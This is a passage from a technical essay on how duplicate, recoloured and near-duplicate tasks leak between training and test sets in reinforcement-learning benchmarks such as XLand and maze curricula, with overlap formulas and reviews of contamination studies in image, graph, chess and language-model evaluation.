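Canonical forms based on a written goal, or on a graph of it, miss goals that mean the same thing but have a different logical structure. Suppose one goal is "(hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere) or (hold the purple sphere and not be near the yellow sphere)", and another is simply "hold the purple sphere". Listing every combination of the two predicates shows that they give the same rewards:

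| Holding purple | Near yellow | Reward for the long goal | Reward for the short goal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

A program can do the same for any two goals:

```
same_goal(goal1, goal2):
    P = all the predicates in either goal
    for each way of making the predicates in P true or false:
        if the simulation allows this combination
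           and the two goals give different rewards:
            return no
    return yes
```

A truth table for d predicates has 2^d rows, one for each combination of truth values. XLand's test games have at most six different predicates each, so the table for a single game has at most 64 rows. Comparing two games with no predicates in common takes up to 4,096 rows. Thirty predicates would take more than a billion, and all 212 of XLand's predicates would take about 6.6 × 10^63. Programs called SAT solvers can often compare much larger formulas by searching directly for a combination on which the formulas differ, but these programs can also take exponential time on difficult cases.

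Truth tables can also serve as canonical forms. The program drops any predicate that never affects the reward, sorts the rest, and writes the reward for each combination of their truth values as a string of zeros and ones. If all combinations are possible, two goals always give the same rewards exactly when their predicates and strings match. To catch duplicates that differ in both wording and colour, the program repeats this for every recolouring and keeps the alphabetically first result.

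The method can miss duplicates, such as "reach red" and "reach red while not standing on blue" in the toy generator, if it includes combinations that never occur. Leaving out those combinations requires knowledge of the simulation, and they may vary from world to world.

### Setting a distance threshold

A filter for near-duplicates needs a measure of distance and a threshold below which two tasks are too similar:

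```
too_close(task, threshold):
    for each held-out task t:
        for each symmetry g:
            if distance(g(task), t) is at most threshold:
                return yes
    return no
```

XLand's distance between two goals is the share of possible combinations of predicate values that only one of the goals rewards. In the table below, A, B, C and D are predicates that can be true or false independently, and the test goal is "A and B". The last column gives an alternative measure, which considers only the combinations that at least one goal rewards and gives the share of those that only one goal rewards.

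| Training goal | XLand's distance | Alternative distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and B and C | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| C and D | 0.375 | 0.86 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With XLand's distance, a threshold of 0.2 rejects only "A and B and C". A threshold of 0.3 also rejects "A" and "A and C". At 0.4, the filter rejects "C and D", which shares no predicates with the test goal, but still accepts "A or B", which uses the same two predicates as that goal.

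Demanding goals make this worse, because they all give no reward most of the time. "A and B and C" gives a reward in only one of the eight combinations of truth values. The distance between two goals of this kind is therefore at most 0.25, and it is about 0.22 if they share no predicates. If the test set contained just one such goal, a threshold of 0.25 would reject every training goal of this kind.

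The alternative distance puts the unrelated goal furthest away, which seems to suit this purpose better. Stooke and colleagues already use the same fraction to measure how competitive a game's two goals are. But the distance compares only rewards, so two goals that are far apart may still require nearly the same behaviour.

A threshold on whole games needs care because the distance between games is averaged over the players. If both games have two players and give the opponent the same goal, averaging halves the distances in the table, so a threshold of 0.2 on games would reject the first four training goals.

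Duplicate worlds are harder still to detect. XLand measures the distance between two worlds as the square root of the sum of squared height differences across tiles. Floors are 0.2 apart in height, and a ramp counts as halfway between the floors it joins. Replacing a ramp with flat floor changes the distance by only 0.1, even if the ramp was the only way up to the goal. Raising every tile of a nine-by-nine world by one level gives a distance of 1.8 but leaves every route as it was. A threshold between these two values would reject the world with the missing ramp as a duplicate and keep the raised copy. Comparing the lengths of the shortest routes between tiles would be more informative, and rotating or reflecting a world does not change those lengths.

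Near-duplicates have no canonical form, because one task can be close to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being close to the third. A simple program therefore has to compare each training task with every held-out one. XLand's distance between goals satisfies the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so a program can skip some of these comparisons. For example, if a test goal is 0.5 away from a reference goal and a training goal is 0.1 away from the same reference, the two must be at least 0.4 apart, and a program looking for closer pairs doesn't need to compare them.

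### Filtering before or during training

Researchers can filter a fixed pool of tasks before training or check each task as the generator produces it. A fixed pool makes slow methods practical because each task needs checking only once. It also lets researchers count the duplicates, inspect what the filter removed, and rerun it if they find a mistake. But the agent can train only on tasks in the pool.

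Checking tasks during training, as in XLand, allows an unlimited supply of tasks and lets the generator adapt to the agent. But the held-out set has to be fixed beforehand, and the check must be fast enough not to slow training. The check must also come after every step that can change a task, because a task that passes and is then altered slightly to make it harder could match a test task.

XLand's developers discarded training games that matched the test set, whereas AdA's developers discarded test candidates whose games were already in their training pool. Simple tasks are the most likely to match, so XLand's approach tends to remove them from training and AdA's tends to remove them from the test set.

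### Losing the simplest tasks

Rejecting whole orbits can quickly use up the simple tasks. If each shape can change colour separately, holding out one version of "a pyramid is near a sphere" removes all nine colour versions.

The smallest mazes in RandomMazes show the same effect. They are three rooms by three and have 192 possible layouts, or 28 if rotations and reflections count as the same. Suppose a researcher holds out 1,000 mazes spread evenly over the 23 sizes, so that about 43 are the smallest size. If all layouts are equally likely, rejecting exact copies removes about 20% of the smallest mazes from training, and also rejecting rotated and reflected copies raises this to about 81%. If the generator picks a new size after each of these rejections, the share of the smallest mazes in training falls from 4.3% to about 0.9%.

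Agents may need easy tasks to learn from. In eight Procgen games, agents that trained only on one difficult level never earned a reward. A filter that removes most of the easy tasks could therefore make an agent worse at the hard ones, and the agent's low test score would then look like a failure to generalise.

The simplest remedy is to leave the smallest tasks out of the main test set, since distinct tasks run out at those sizes. Researchers who want to test on them can reserve a few orbits of each size and check how many remain for training. Reporting the share of tasks that the filter rejects at each size would show whether filtering has changed what the agent learns from.

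## How duplicates inflate a generalisation score

Duplicate tasks that the filter misses, or that no filter is designed to catch, can raise an agent's test score. The increase depends on how many test tasks also appeared in training and how much better the agent does on them than on new tasks. Arithmetic gives a fair estimate of the overlap, but the difference in score has to be measured in experiments, and the results vary widely.

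### How much of the test training has covered

Take a generator that can produce N tasks, all equally likely. One training draw misses a given test task with probability 1 − 1/N, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. The chance that training included the task is therefore

overlap = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n ≈ 1 − exp(−n/N)

This is also the expected share of a random test set that already appeared in training. It is close to n/N while n is small compared with N, and reaches one half at about 0.7N draws and 95% at 3N.

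If symmetric versions count as the same task, what matters is whether training has visited the task's orbit. With g versions in each orbit there are N/g orbits, so N/g replaces N:

overlap ≈ 1 − exp(−gn/N)

For a generator with 1 billion tasks and a training run of 10 million draws, about 1% of test tasks have an exact copy in training. If each task has 216 versions, the most that XLand's recolourings can produce, the tasks form only 4.6 million orbits, and about 88% of test tasks have at least one version in training. The same two formulas give the 0.9% and 36% reported earlier for the toy generator.

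Training visits each orbit gn/N times on average, which is 2.16 in this example. It never visits the orbits of about 12% of the test tasks. It visits those of 25% once, those of 27% twice and those of the remaining 37% three times or more.

### When some tasks are likelier than others

Few generators make all their tasks equally likely. If task i has probability pᵢ in both training and testing, the overlap is

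sum over all tasks of pᵢ × (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n)

The first factor is the chance of drawing the task at test time, and the second is the chance that training included it. Both are high for common tasks.

Suppose half the draws from the generator with 1 billion tasks go to 1,000 easy ones. After 10 million draws, it has produced each easy task about 5,000 times but only 0.5% of the others. The overlap is just over 50%, compared with 1% when all tasks are equally likely. Unequal probabilities raise the overlap whenever a generator has many more tasks than training has draws, but they can lower it in a long training run on a small generator. With 1,000 equally likely tasks and 5,000 draws, the overlap is 99.3%. If half the draws go to ten of the tasks, it falls to 96%, because the other 990 come up less often.

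Orbits also differ in size. A game such as Hide and Seek has only one version, so if all games are equally likely, its orbit is 216 times less likely to come up than the orbit of a game with 216 versions.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports the overlap between training and test positions for neural networks that judge chess moves without searching ahead. The training set had about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023, and the test set had about 62,000 positions from 1,000 games played in March. Of the test positions, 14.7% had also appeared in training, mostly positions from very early in the game, because players repeat popular openings. Chess allows so many positions that the formula for equally likely tasks would put the overlap at practically zero. In a separate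 test on 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training.

Ruoss and colleagues kept the repeated positions to avoid skewing the test. This is reasonable for estimating how well a network judges positions from real games, since those include openings. It is less suitable for measuring generalisation, and also reporting a separate score for the unrepeated positions would have served both purposes.

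Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, also used 10 million Lichess games, but their networks had to work out the full state of the board from the list of moves. They assigned games to training or validation by hashing each game's identifier. Games in the two sets can still share an opening, just as different seeds can produce the same level. They warn that a strong score on held-out human games may reflect memorised openings, so they added test games made of random legal moves. Scores on human games had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but scores on random games of the same length still differed between network designs at about 43 million. This comparison doesn't show how much the repeated openings contributed to the scores on human games, because random games differ from human ones in many other ways.

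### From overlap to score

If a share s of the test tasks has leaked into training, the measured score is a weighted average:

measured = (1 − s) × new + s × seen

Here "new" is the agent's average score on the test tasks that training did not include, and "seen" is its average on those that it did. Subtracting the score on new tasks gives the inflation:

measured − new = s × (seen − new)

If the agent scores as well on the leaked tasks as it did in training, leakage shrinks the measured generalisation gap by s, the share of test tasks that leaked. If 20% of the test tasks leaked, the measured gap is a fifth smaller than the gap on unseen tasks alone.

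Recoloured copies make the inflation harder to estimate. In the example with 1 billion tasks, 1% of test tasks had an exact copy in training and another 87% had only recoloured copies. Suppose the agent scores 0.50 on new tasks and 0.90 on exact repeats. Its measured score is 0.504 if it treats recoloured tasks as new, and 0.85 if it carries its solutions over to them perfectly. The 88% overlap therefore determines only the maximum inflation, and the actual amount depends on how well the agent carries its solutions over to recoloured tasks.

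Researchers can test separately for this kind of transfer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests whether chess programs evaluate a position and its mirrored version alike, using 400,000 positions from master-level games. For other transformations of the board, it uses only positions without pawns or castling rights, presumably because pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the pieces started.

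Leakage can also put the wrong agent first. In this example, 20% of the test tasks have leaked:

| Agent | New tasks | Seen tasks | Measured score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

B is better at new tasks, but A has the higher measured score because it has memorised more. A leads by 0.45 on seen tasks and trails by 0.10 on new ones, so it overtakes B once s passes 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or about 18%. If the two agents did equally well on seen tasks, leaked tasks would narrow the gap between their scores, but B would stay ahead unless every test task had leaked. Leaks are therefore most likely to change rankings when the agents differ in how much they can memorise, as a large and a small network might.

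A researcher who knows what share s of the test tasks leaked, but not the agent's score on them, can still set limits on its score on new tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1, that score is at least (measured − s) ÷ (1 − s) and at most measured ÷ (1 − s). For agent A, the limits are 0.34 and 0.59, too far apart to be much use. When the leak is small, the limits are tight. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles. Even if it solved every puzzle whose starting position had appeared in training, it must have solved at least 95.3% of the others.

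### Isomorphic graphs in training and test sets

The best evidence on duplicates that differ only in their labels comes from graph classification. In *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets*, Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2019) examined 54 data sets used to test graph classifiers. Many of the graphs represent molecules, with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges, and the classifier has to predict a property such as toxicity. Ivanov and colleagues used McKay's program nauty to find isomorphic graphs, which correspond to tasks in the same orbit.

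In more than 80% of the collections, at least a tenth of the graphs had an isomorphic partner. This count ignored vertex labels, such as the chemical element of each atom. In MUTAG, a collection of 188 molecules, 42% of the graphs had a partner when labels were ignored, but only 19% did when labels also had to match. Small graphs were the most likely to repeat, as with small mazes. The five collections whose graphs averaged more than 100 vertices had few or no isomorphic graphs.

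Some isomorphic graphs had different correct answers. In one artificial collection, all 300 graphs have the same structure and differ only in the numbers attached to their vertices. When isomorphic graphs have different answers, the comparison has left out a difference that affects the answer. The same check would be useful for a task filter. If two tasks share a canonical form but the solution to one fails in the other, the canonical form has left out a difference that affects the solution.

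To measure how much duplicates could raise a classifier's accuracy, Ivanov and colleagues added a look-up to three existing methods. If a test graph had isomorphic copies in the training set, and all the copies had the same label, the look-up returned that label. Otherwise the method classified the graph as usual. The table shows the percentage of test graphs each method classified correctly, averaged over ten ways of splitting the data. IMDB-BINARY contains networks of film actors, and the classifier has to predict the genre.

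| Method | MUTAG | MUTAG with look-up | IMDB-BINARY | IMDB-BINARY with look-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network | 82.9 | 86.7 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| Weisfeiler-Leman fingerprints | 86.2 | 90.7 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Counts of each kind of vertex | 83.6 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 75.0 |

The look-up raised scores by up to 4.5 points and changed the ranking of the methods in both collections, even though it adds no knowledge of molecules or films. On IMDB-BINARY, simple vertex counts rose from last place to second. The fingerprint method gained almost nothing there, probably because it already classified 99% of the repeated graphs correctly. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that duplicates could inflate accuracy on these collections by up to 5%.

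They also tried using the look-up for every repeated graph, including those whose copies had conflicting answers. This often did worse than the original method. Their cleaned collections therefore keep one graph from each orbit if the answers agree, and drop the whole orbit if they don't.

### Near-duplicate photographs in CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are widely used collections of tiny photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for test images with near-duplicates in the training set. They trained a small neural network on the training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image to each test image. One person then checked the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row that were clearly different.

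They counted two images as duplicates if they were nearly identical, came from the same photograph with changes such as a colour shift, or were so alike that it would take a second look to tell them apart. By this standard, 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set. Including duplicates within the test sets brings the totals to about 3.3% and 10%. Recht and colleagues had earlier put the figure for CIFAR-10 at 8%, so the count seems to depend heavily on the search method and the definition of a duplicate.

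Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new photographs from the same source and tested six networks on the old and new sets. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. In their abstract, they describe a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy, but their detailed results show that these figures are increases in the error rate relative to its original value. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 two networks whose error rates had been 0.01 points apart changed places.

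The stable rankings are only partly reassuring. All six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set, so they probably benefited similarly from the duplicates. Barz and Denzler suggest that the duplicates may have kept smaller networks from being published, if those networks generalised as well but could not memorise as much.

Only part of the rise in errors came from losing the duplicates. The network ResNet-110 misclassified 26.05% of the original CIFAR-100 test images but only 2.9% of those with duplicates in training. The inflation formula gives an error rate of 28.3% on the remaining images, so the duplicates had lowered the overall error rate by about 2.3 points. On the new test set the error rate was 29.2%, 3.2 points above the original. The other 0.9 points must come from the replacement photographs, of which the network got roughly 38% wrong. By the same calculation,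 the duplicates account for only about 0.15 points of the 0.51-point rise on CIFAR-10. The replacements were evidently harder than the average test image, perhaps because Barz and Denzler accepted only photographs that did not closely resemble any training image.

A comparison of seen and new generated tasks could easily mislead in the same way. Simple tasks are the most likely to repeat, so an agent may do better on seen tasks because they are easy rather than because it remembers them. Researchers would need to compare seen and new tasks of the same size and difficulty.

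In some tests, near-duplicates make almost no difference. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes image classifiers that first train on 300 million general images and then learn a specific task. Fewer than 50,000 of the general images were duplicates or near-duplicates of test images, and removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the results. A likely reason is that the general images have different labels from the test images, so having seen a picture before doesn't reveal the correct test label.

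### Remembering a task after one or two meetings

A serious objection to worrying about overlap in reinforcement learning is that an agent can hardly memorise a task it meets only once or twice in billions of training steps. Its scores on seen and new tasks should therefore be nearly equal. If they differ by only 0.01, even an overlap of 88% inflates the score by less than 0.01.

An agent may play a task many times even if the generator produces it only once. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes two ways of choosing tasks for its agent, AdA. One filters for tasks of suitable difficulty, and AdA plays each task that passes for 30 episodes, with up to six attempts per episode. The other keeps an archive of the most useful tasks, where a task can stay indefinitely.

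The original XLand agents also repeated their tasks. A final-generation agent trained for 200 billion steps, or about 222 million episodes. That averages about 65 episodes per task over 3.4 million different tasks, and more than 300 per game over 700,000 games.

The objection fits CoinRun better, at least when agents have an unlimited supply of levels and rarely meet the same one twice. With a limited supply, agents soon repeat levels. In one of their maze experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 20,000 levels for 256 million steps, with at most 500 steps per episode, so the agents played each maze at least 25 times on average. They still did considerably better on those mazes than on new ones. However, this result cannot isolate the effect of repetition, because when the length of training is fixed, adding levels increases variety but also reduces the number of times the agent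 plays each one.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) separated them in an experiment with language models, reported in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They put some multiple-choice questions and their answers into the training text a set number of times and kept other questions out. The models ranged from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and larger models trained on proportionally more text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

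| Model size (parameters) | Not in training | 4 times | 12 times | 32 times | 144 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four repetitions raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by more than 15. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single appearance adds up to 3 points. In preliminary runs, the gain was often one or two points, within their margin of error. The objection is therefore roughly right for a task that an agent meets once, but it would be badly wrong for one it plays 30 times.

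Models can also forget repeated questions as they train on new text. When the smallest model trained on much more text, 12 repetitions no longer had a measurable effect. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted questions up to 144 times early in training, and the advantage disappeared after enough new text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found the same pattern in a similar experiment, except that the effect of 144 repetitions remained detectable. Repetitions spread throughout training tended to have a stronger effect than those concentrated near the end. This matters for generators that repeatedly produce the same simple tasks, because the agent encounters them throughout training. Model size probably affects forgetting too, since *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models memorised faster and forgot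 less.

These numbers don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because the inserted text contained the correct answers but an agent has to find a solution by trial and error. An agent may learn very little about a task from an episode in which it never earns a reward, so it probably learns less from one encounter with a task than a language model learns from reading a question and its answer once.

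### AdA's two task pools

AdA's pool of 25 billion tasks produced better agents than its pool of 200 million. The developers trained a smaller and a larger network on each pool, for 25 billion steps per run. They present the results as curves and do not quantify the differences.

The agents can have used only a tiny part of either pool. An attempt lasts 75 to 300 steps, and an episode has one to six attempts. If both are spread evenly over their ranges, 30 episodes take about 20,000 steps, so 25 billion steps cover roughly 1.3 million tasks. The table applies this estimate to each pool.

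| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worlds × games | 4,000 × 50,000 | 50,000 × 500,000 |
| Share of the pool used in training | 0.6% | 0.005% |
| Training tasks per world | 320 | 25 |
| Training tasks per game | 25 | 2.5 |

With either pool, the agent would seldom have drawn the same combination of world and game twice, so repeated tasks cannot explain why the smaller pool gave worse results. More likely, the agents overfitted to the smaller pool's 4,000 worlds or 50,000 games. The objection is based on how often an agent meets each complete task, which doesn't measure how often it meets the same world or the same game.

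The larger network gained more from the larger pool, which fits the pattern in language models. The experiment measures what agents lose when they train on less variety. It does not measure inflation from duplicates, because none of the test games or world layouts appeared in training. The developers changed the number of worlds and the number of games together, so the experiment also cannot show which mattered more. All four agents spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating a teacher that had trained on the smaller pool, which may have narrowed the difference.

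### Planting test tasks in training

No known study has removed duplicates from a reinforcement-learning test set and rescored the same agents, either in an open-ended environment such as XLand or in a simpler one. Keshari rescored Procgen agents on the same levels after changing how they chose their actions. On held-out levels, one policy scored 5.1 times as much as random play when it sampled actions from its own probabilities, but below random play when it always took its most probable action. Such choices can evidently affect scores a great deal, so a study of duplicates would have to keep them fixed.

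Bordt and colleagues' method would suit generated tasks well. Researchers could generate a set of test tasks, plant a random selection of them in training a fixed number of times, and keep the rest out. Because the selection is random, the planted tasks would be about as hard as the others, which avoids the problem with the replacement photographs in CIFAR. Planting only recoloured copies of some tasks would show how useful it is to filter out such copies. Varying the number of plantings and the network size would show when the objection about rare meetings holds.

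This would take few tasks. If an agent's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, comparing 1,000 planted tasks with 1,000 unplanted ones would usually detect a difference of 0.05 in average score. In a run like XLand's, with 3.4 million training tasks, 1,000 planted tasks would make up about 0.03% of the total, too few to change much else about what the agent learns.

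## Leakage through curricula, model selection and repeated testing

Test tasks can influence which agents and methods researchers keep, even if no agent trains on them. Suppose a researcher trains an agent with 24 different settings, runs each version on the test tasks, and publishes the best score. That score is probably too high, even though a duplicate filter would find no test tasks in the training set. If all 24 settings were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 0.05, the best score would overstate the agent's true level by about 0.10 on average. Retraining and retesting the winner removes this error, but it doesn't correct for a setting that happens to suit these test tasks better than others of the same kind.

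### How XLand chose its agents

In XLand, a program made choices like this throughout training. Stooke and colleagues used population-based training, in which several agents learn side by side and copies of the better ones replace the worse:

1. The generator proposes a task. The agent plays it ten times, and so does a policy that acts at random.
2. The agent trains on the task only if it seldom scores high, it usually beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. Five thresholds, which differ from agent to agent, define "seldom", "high" and so on.
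3. Every so often, the program compares the agents' scores on the validation tasks.
4. If one agent is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, a copy of it takes the other's place. The copy keeps the same network and almost the same thresholds, which the program alters slightly.

In the first two generations, the measure was the share of validation tasks in which the agent earned any reward. In later generations, each of the agent's scores was divided by an estimate of the best achievable score, and the measures were the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of the results.

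The validation tasks therefore helped decide what the agents trained on, although no agent trained on a validation task. Stooke and colleagues reported their results on the test set, which was not used for this selection. The benefit of population-based training carried over to that set. When they replaced population-based training with a simple comparison of eight agents, the best agent did about 20% worse.

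They also tracked test scores through all five generations and used them to compare versions of the method. Any design decision based on those scores would have leaked some information about the test tasks, but a few such decisions could hardly have fitted the agents to 1,678 pairs of worlds and games.

### Curricula that search for levels

An adaptive curriculum picks training levels according to how the agent is doing. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score each level by how badly the agent predicted its own future reward there. At the start of each episode, their program picks either a new level or an old one. If it picks an old one, the chance that it picks level i is

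(1 − ρ) × S(i) + ρ × T(i)

S(i) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where rank 1 goes to the level with the largest prediction errors. T(i) is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level, which keeps the scores from going out of date. ρ controls the mixture of S and T, and β controls how much more weight top-ranked levels get in S. With three levels and β = 1, S gives them shares of 55%, 27% and 18%. With β = 0.3, the shares are 89%, 9% and 2%, so the agent plays a few levels again and again.

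On Procgen, the researchers applied this method to 200 fixed training levels per game and significantly improved test scores in 10 of the 16 games. The curriculum could not move towards the test levels because it only reordered a fixed list. With an unlimited generator, the search can reach any level the generator can produce.

Many such searches look for levels with high regret, which is the best reward that any policy could earn on a level minus the reward the agent does earn. Mastered levels have no regret, and neither do impossible ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret with a second agent. They train three neural networks together: one builds mazes and the other two try to solve them. The builder's reward is

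regret ≈ best reward of the second agent − average reward of the first agent

A quick solution earns more than a slow one, so the builder gains most from the easiest maze that only the second agent can solve. As the first agent improves, the builder has to make harder mazes.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) replaced the trained builder with a program that generates random mazes, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the mazes with the highest estimates for training. After fewer than 250 million steps, their agents outperformed those that Dennis and colleagues had trained for 3 billion. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored mazes and keeps the changed versions with high estimated regret.

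A search of this kind can fill its store with near-duplicates. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with a generator that makes T-shaped mazes half the time. The agent cannot see the goal in these mazes, so it has to guess, and training cannot remove the regret. The T-mazes all play identically, although random surroundings make each layout unique.

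Their remedy is to build a series of stores of mazes and reject a new maze if everything the agent observes in it matches a maze in an earlier store. The same rule could compare training levels with test levels. It would detect copies that differ only in places the agent never looks, but its results would change with the agent's policy.

### Mazes that a random generator could make

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on human-designed mazes, including Four Rooms, 16 Rooms, a spiral called Labyrinth, and Maze, which has many dead ends. Later papers often describe such mazes as outside the training distribution. The number of walls the generator is allowed to place largely determines whether it could produce them.

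The generator of Jiang, Dennis and colleagues places up to 25 or 50 wall blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. It picks a random cell for each block and adds nothing if that cell already holds one. The table gives estimates of how many blocks three kinds of maze need on this grid, assuming that neighbouring rooms share one doorway and corridors are one cell wide.

| Kind of maze | Blocks needed | Possible with 25 blocks | Possible with 50 blocks |
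|---|---:|---|---|
| Four rooms | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Sixteen rooms | 45 | No | Yes |
| Corridors without loops, filling the grid | 72 | No | No |

Dennis and colleagues say that Four Rooms lies within the training distribution but is unlikely to be generated. Under the rules above, the probability that 25 random blocks form one particular four-room layout is about 2 × 10^−28, so an agent that trains on random mazes will almost certainly never see it.

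That figure doesn't apply to a curriculum that edits its stored mazes, because edits that keep regret high can bring a maze closer to a test maze's room layout a few walls at a time. If the edits reproduce that layout exactly, the agent trains on a test maze unless a filter checks each maze after editing. Edits that stop just short of it still leave the agent training on near-duplicates.

Test information leaks into training when researchers choose a curriculum's settings according to how well the resulting agents do on the test mazes. If the curriculum drifts towards rooms and corridors without any information from the test, the drift reflects something useful about mazes and is not leakage.

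### Settings chosen on the test mazes

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues chose the settings with the best average reward on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, which they call validation levels, and then reported results on the same three mazes. For level replay alone, they searched over 24 combinations of settings. They also added four mazes to the test. Labyrinth2 is a rotated copy of Labyrinth, and Maze2 is a variant of Maze. PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor have a new layout for each attempt, so scores on them are better evidence of generalisation.

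The final scores come from ten training runs per method, while the search used three per setting, so lucky runs probably had little effect on the final scores. Settings that suit the three mazes well could still have raised them.

Beukman and colleagues also tuned on their evaluation mazes, choosing among 32 combinations of settings. They tuned the baseline, level replay, and then used most of the same settings for their own method. Both methods' scores may be too high, but the comparison probably favours level replay.

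Test results can also influence the choice of experiment. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues trained agents on mazes with budgets of 25 and 50 blocks. With 50 blocks, agents trained on random mazes solved most of the test mazes almost every time, and the methods hardly differed. They therefore based their main results on 25 blocks, as they explain in an appendix. This choice is a sensible way to tell methods apart, but readers who see only the main results will overestimate how much a curriculum matters.

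No known experiment has measured how much tuning on the test mazes raises scores. *TRACED* (2025), which presents another regret-based curriculum, gives an idea of how much it could raise them. The paper compares several values of its method's two adjustable weights on twelve held-out mazes. With the published weights, agents solved one maze, 16Rooms2, in 72% of attempts. Changing one or both weights by a quarter gave 78% in one case and 10% or less in the other four. Each alternative had only one training run, so luck may account for much of the spread. If so, picking the best result on a few mazes would favor lucky runs.

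### Testing on fresh levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) criticised both the curricula and the tests. Computing regret exactly is impractical in most environments, so researchers estimate it. A common estimate takes the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level and subtracts the reward it now expects. In a simulated robot-navigation task, this estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and it tended to be slightly higher on levels the agent already solved.

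The curricula consequently stored many levels from which agents had little left to learn. Averaged over training, agents succeeded in 84% of attempts on the levels stored by level replay and 97% on those stored by ACCEL. This makes it less likely that these searches reach difficult test mazes. Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, which favors levels the agent solves about half the time.

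They also argued that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary, so a good average on them says little about levels in general. Their alternative test has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 new levels and make sure that each can be solved.
2. Run the agent ten times on each level.
3. Pick out the levels where it did worst, such as the bottom 1%.
4. Run the agent on those levels again, and report only the new results.

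The second run matters because the levels with the lowest scores in the first run tend to be ones where the agent was unlucky. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every level. After ten attempts at each of 10,000 levels, its measured success rate on the worst 100 will be about 58%. On the second run, its rate on those same levels will be about 90%.

In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but the new method was clearly the best on the worst-case test, a real difference that the hand-designed mazes did not reveal. The worst-case test is narrower in scope, however, because its levels come from the same kind of generator as the training levels. They have at most 60 walls, so the test cannot show how agents would handle a maze that needs 72. The same paper also introduced both the test and the method that does best on it, so results from other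 groups carry more weight.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of test for ATLAS, which designs instructions and levels together. A typical instruction is "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random pairs of an instruction and a level are impossible, for example because the level has no ball or no red square. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. ATLAS stores pairs with high estimated regret, and one version also edits both the instruction and the level.

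On 150 hand-designed problems, the versions with and without editing reached similar final scores, although those with editing improved faster early on. On the worst of a large set of sampled problems, the versions with editing were consistently better. As in *No Regrets*, the sampled problems showed a difference that the final scores on the hand-designed problems did not.

### The same mazes year after year

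Researchers have reused the hand-made mazes, or close variants of them, since 2020. *TRACED* uses twelve mazes, including a version of 16 Rooms. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) reports results on eight human-designed mazes, and *PACE* (2026) uses twelve, following earlier work. Beukman and colleagues used ten, including Labyrinth, LabyrinthFlipped and Labyrinth2. If LabyrinthFlipped is a flipped copy of Labyrinth, as its name suggests, three of the ten are versions of one maze, which therefore counts three times in the average.

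Even if every group tuned its agents on other mazes, the field would still select methods by their scores on these test mazes, because researchers tend to build on methods that beat earlier scores and abandon those that don't. After several rounds, the remaining methods may suit labyrinths and rows of rooms better than mazes in general. Some recent papers add tests that are harder to fit in this way. *PACE*, for example, reports that its agents succeeded in 72.3% of attempts on a large version of PerfectMaze.

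Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, showed how repeated use of a test set can mislead. They created data with 10,000 random features and two equally likely labels assigned at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then kept features that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and the holdout (test) set. A classifier built from 500 of these features scored about 63% on the holdout set.

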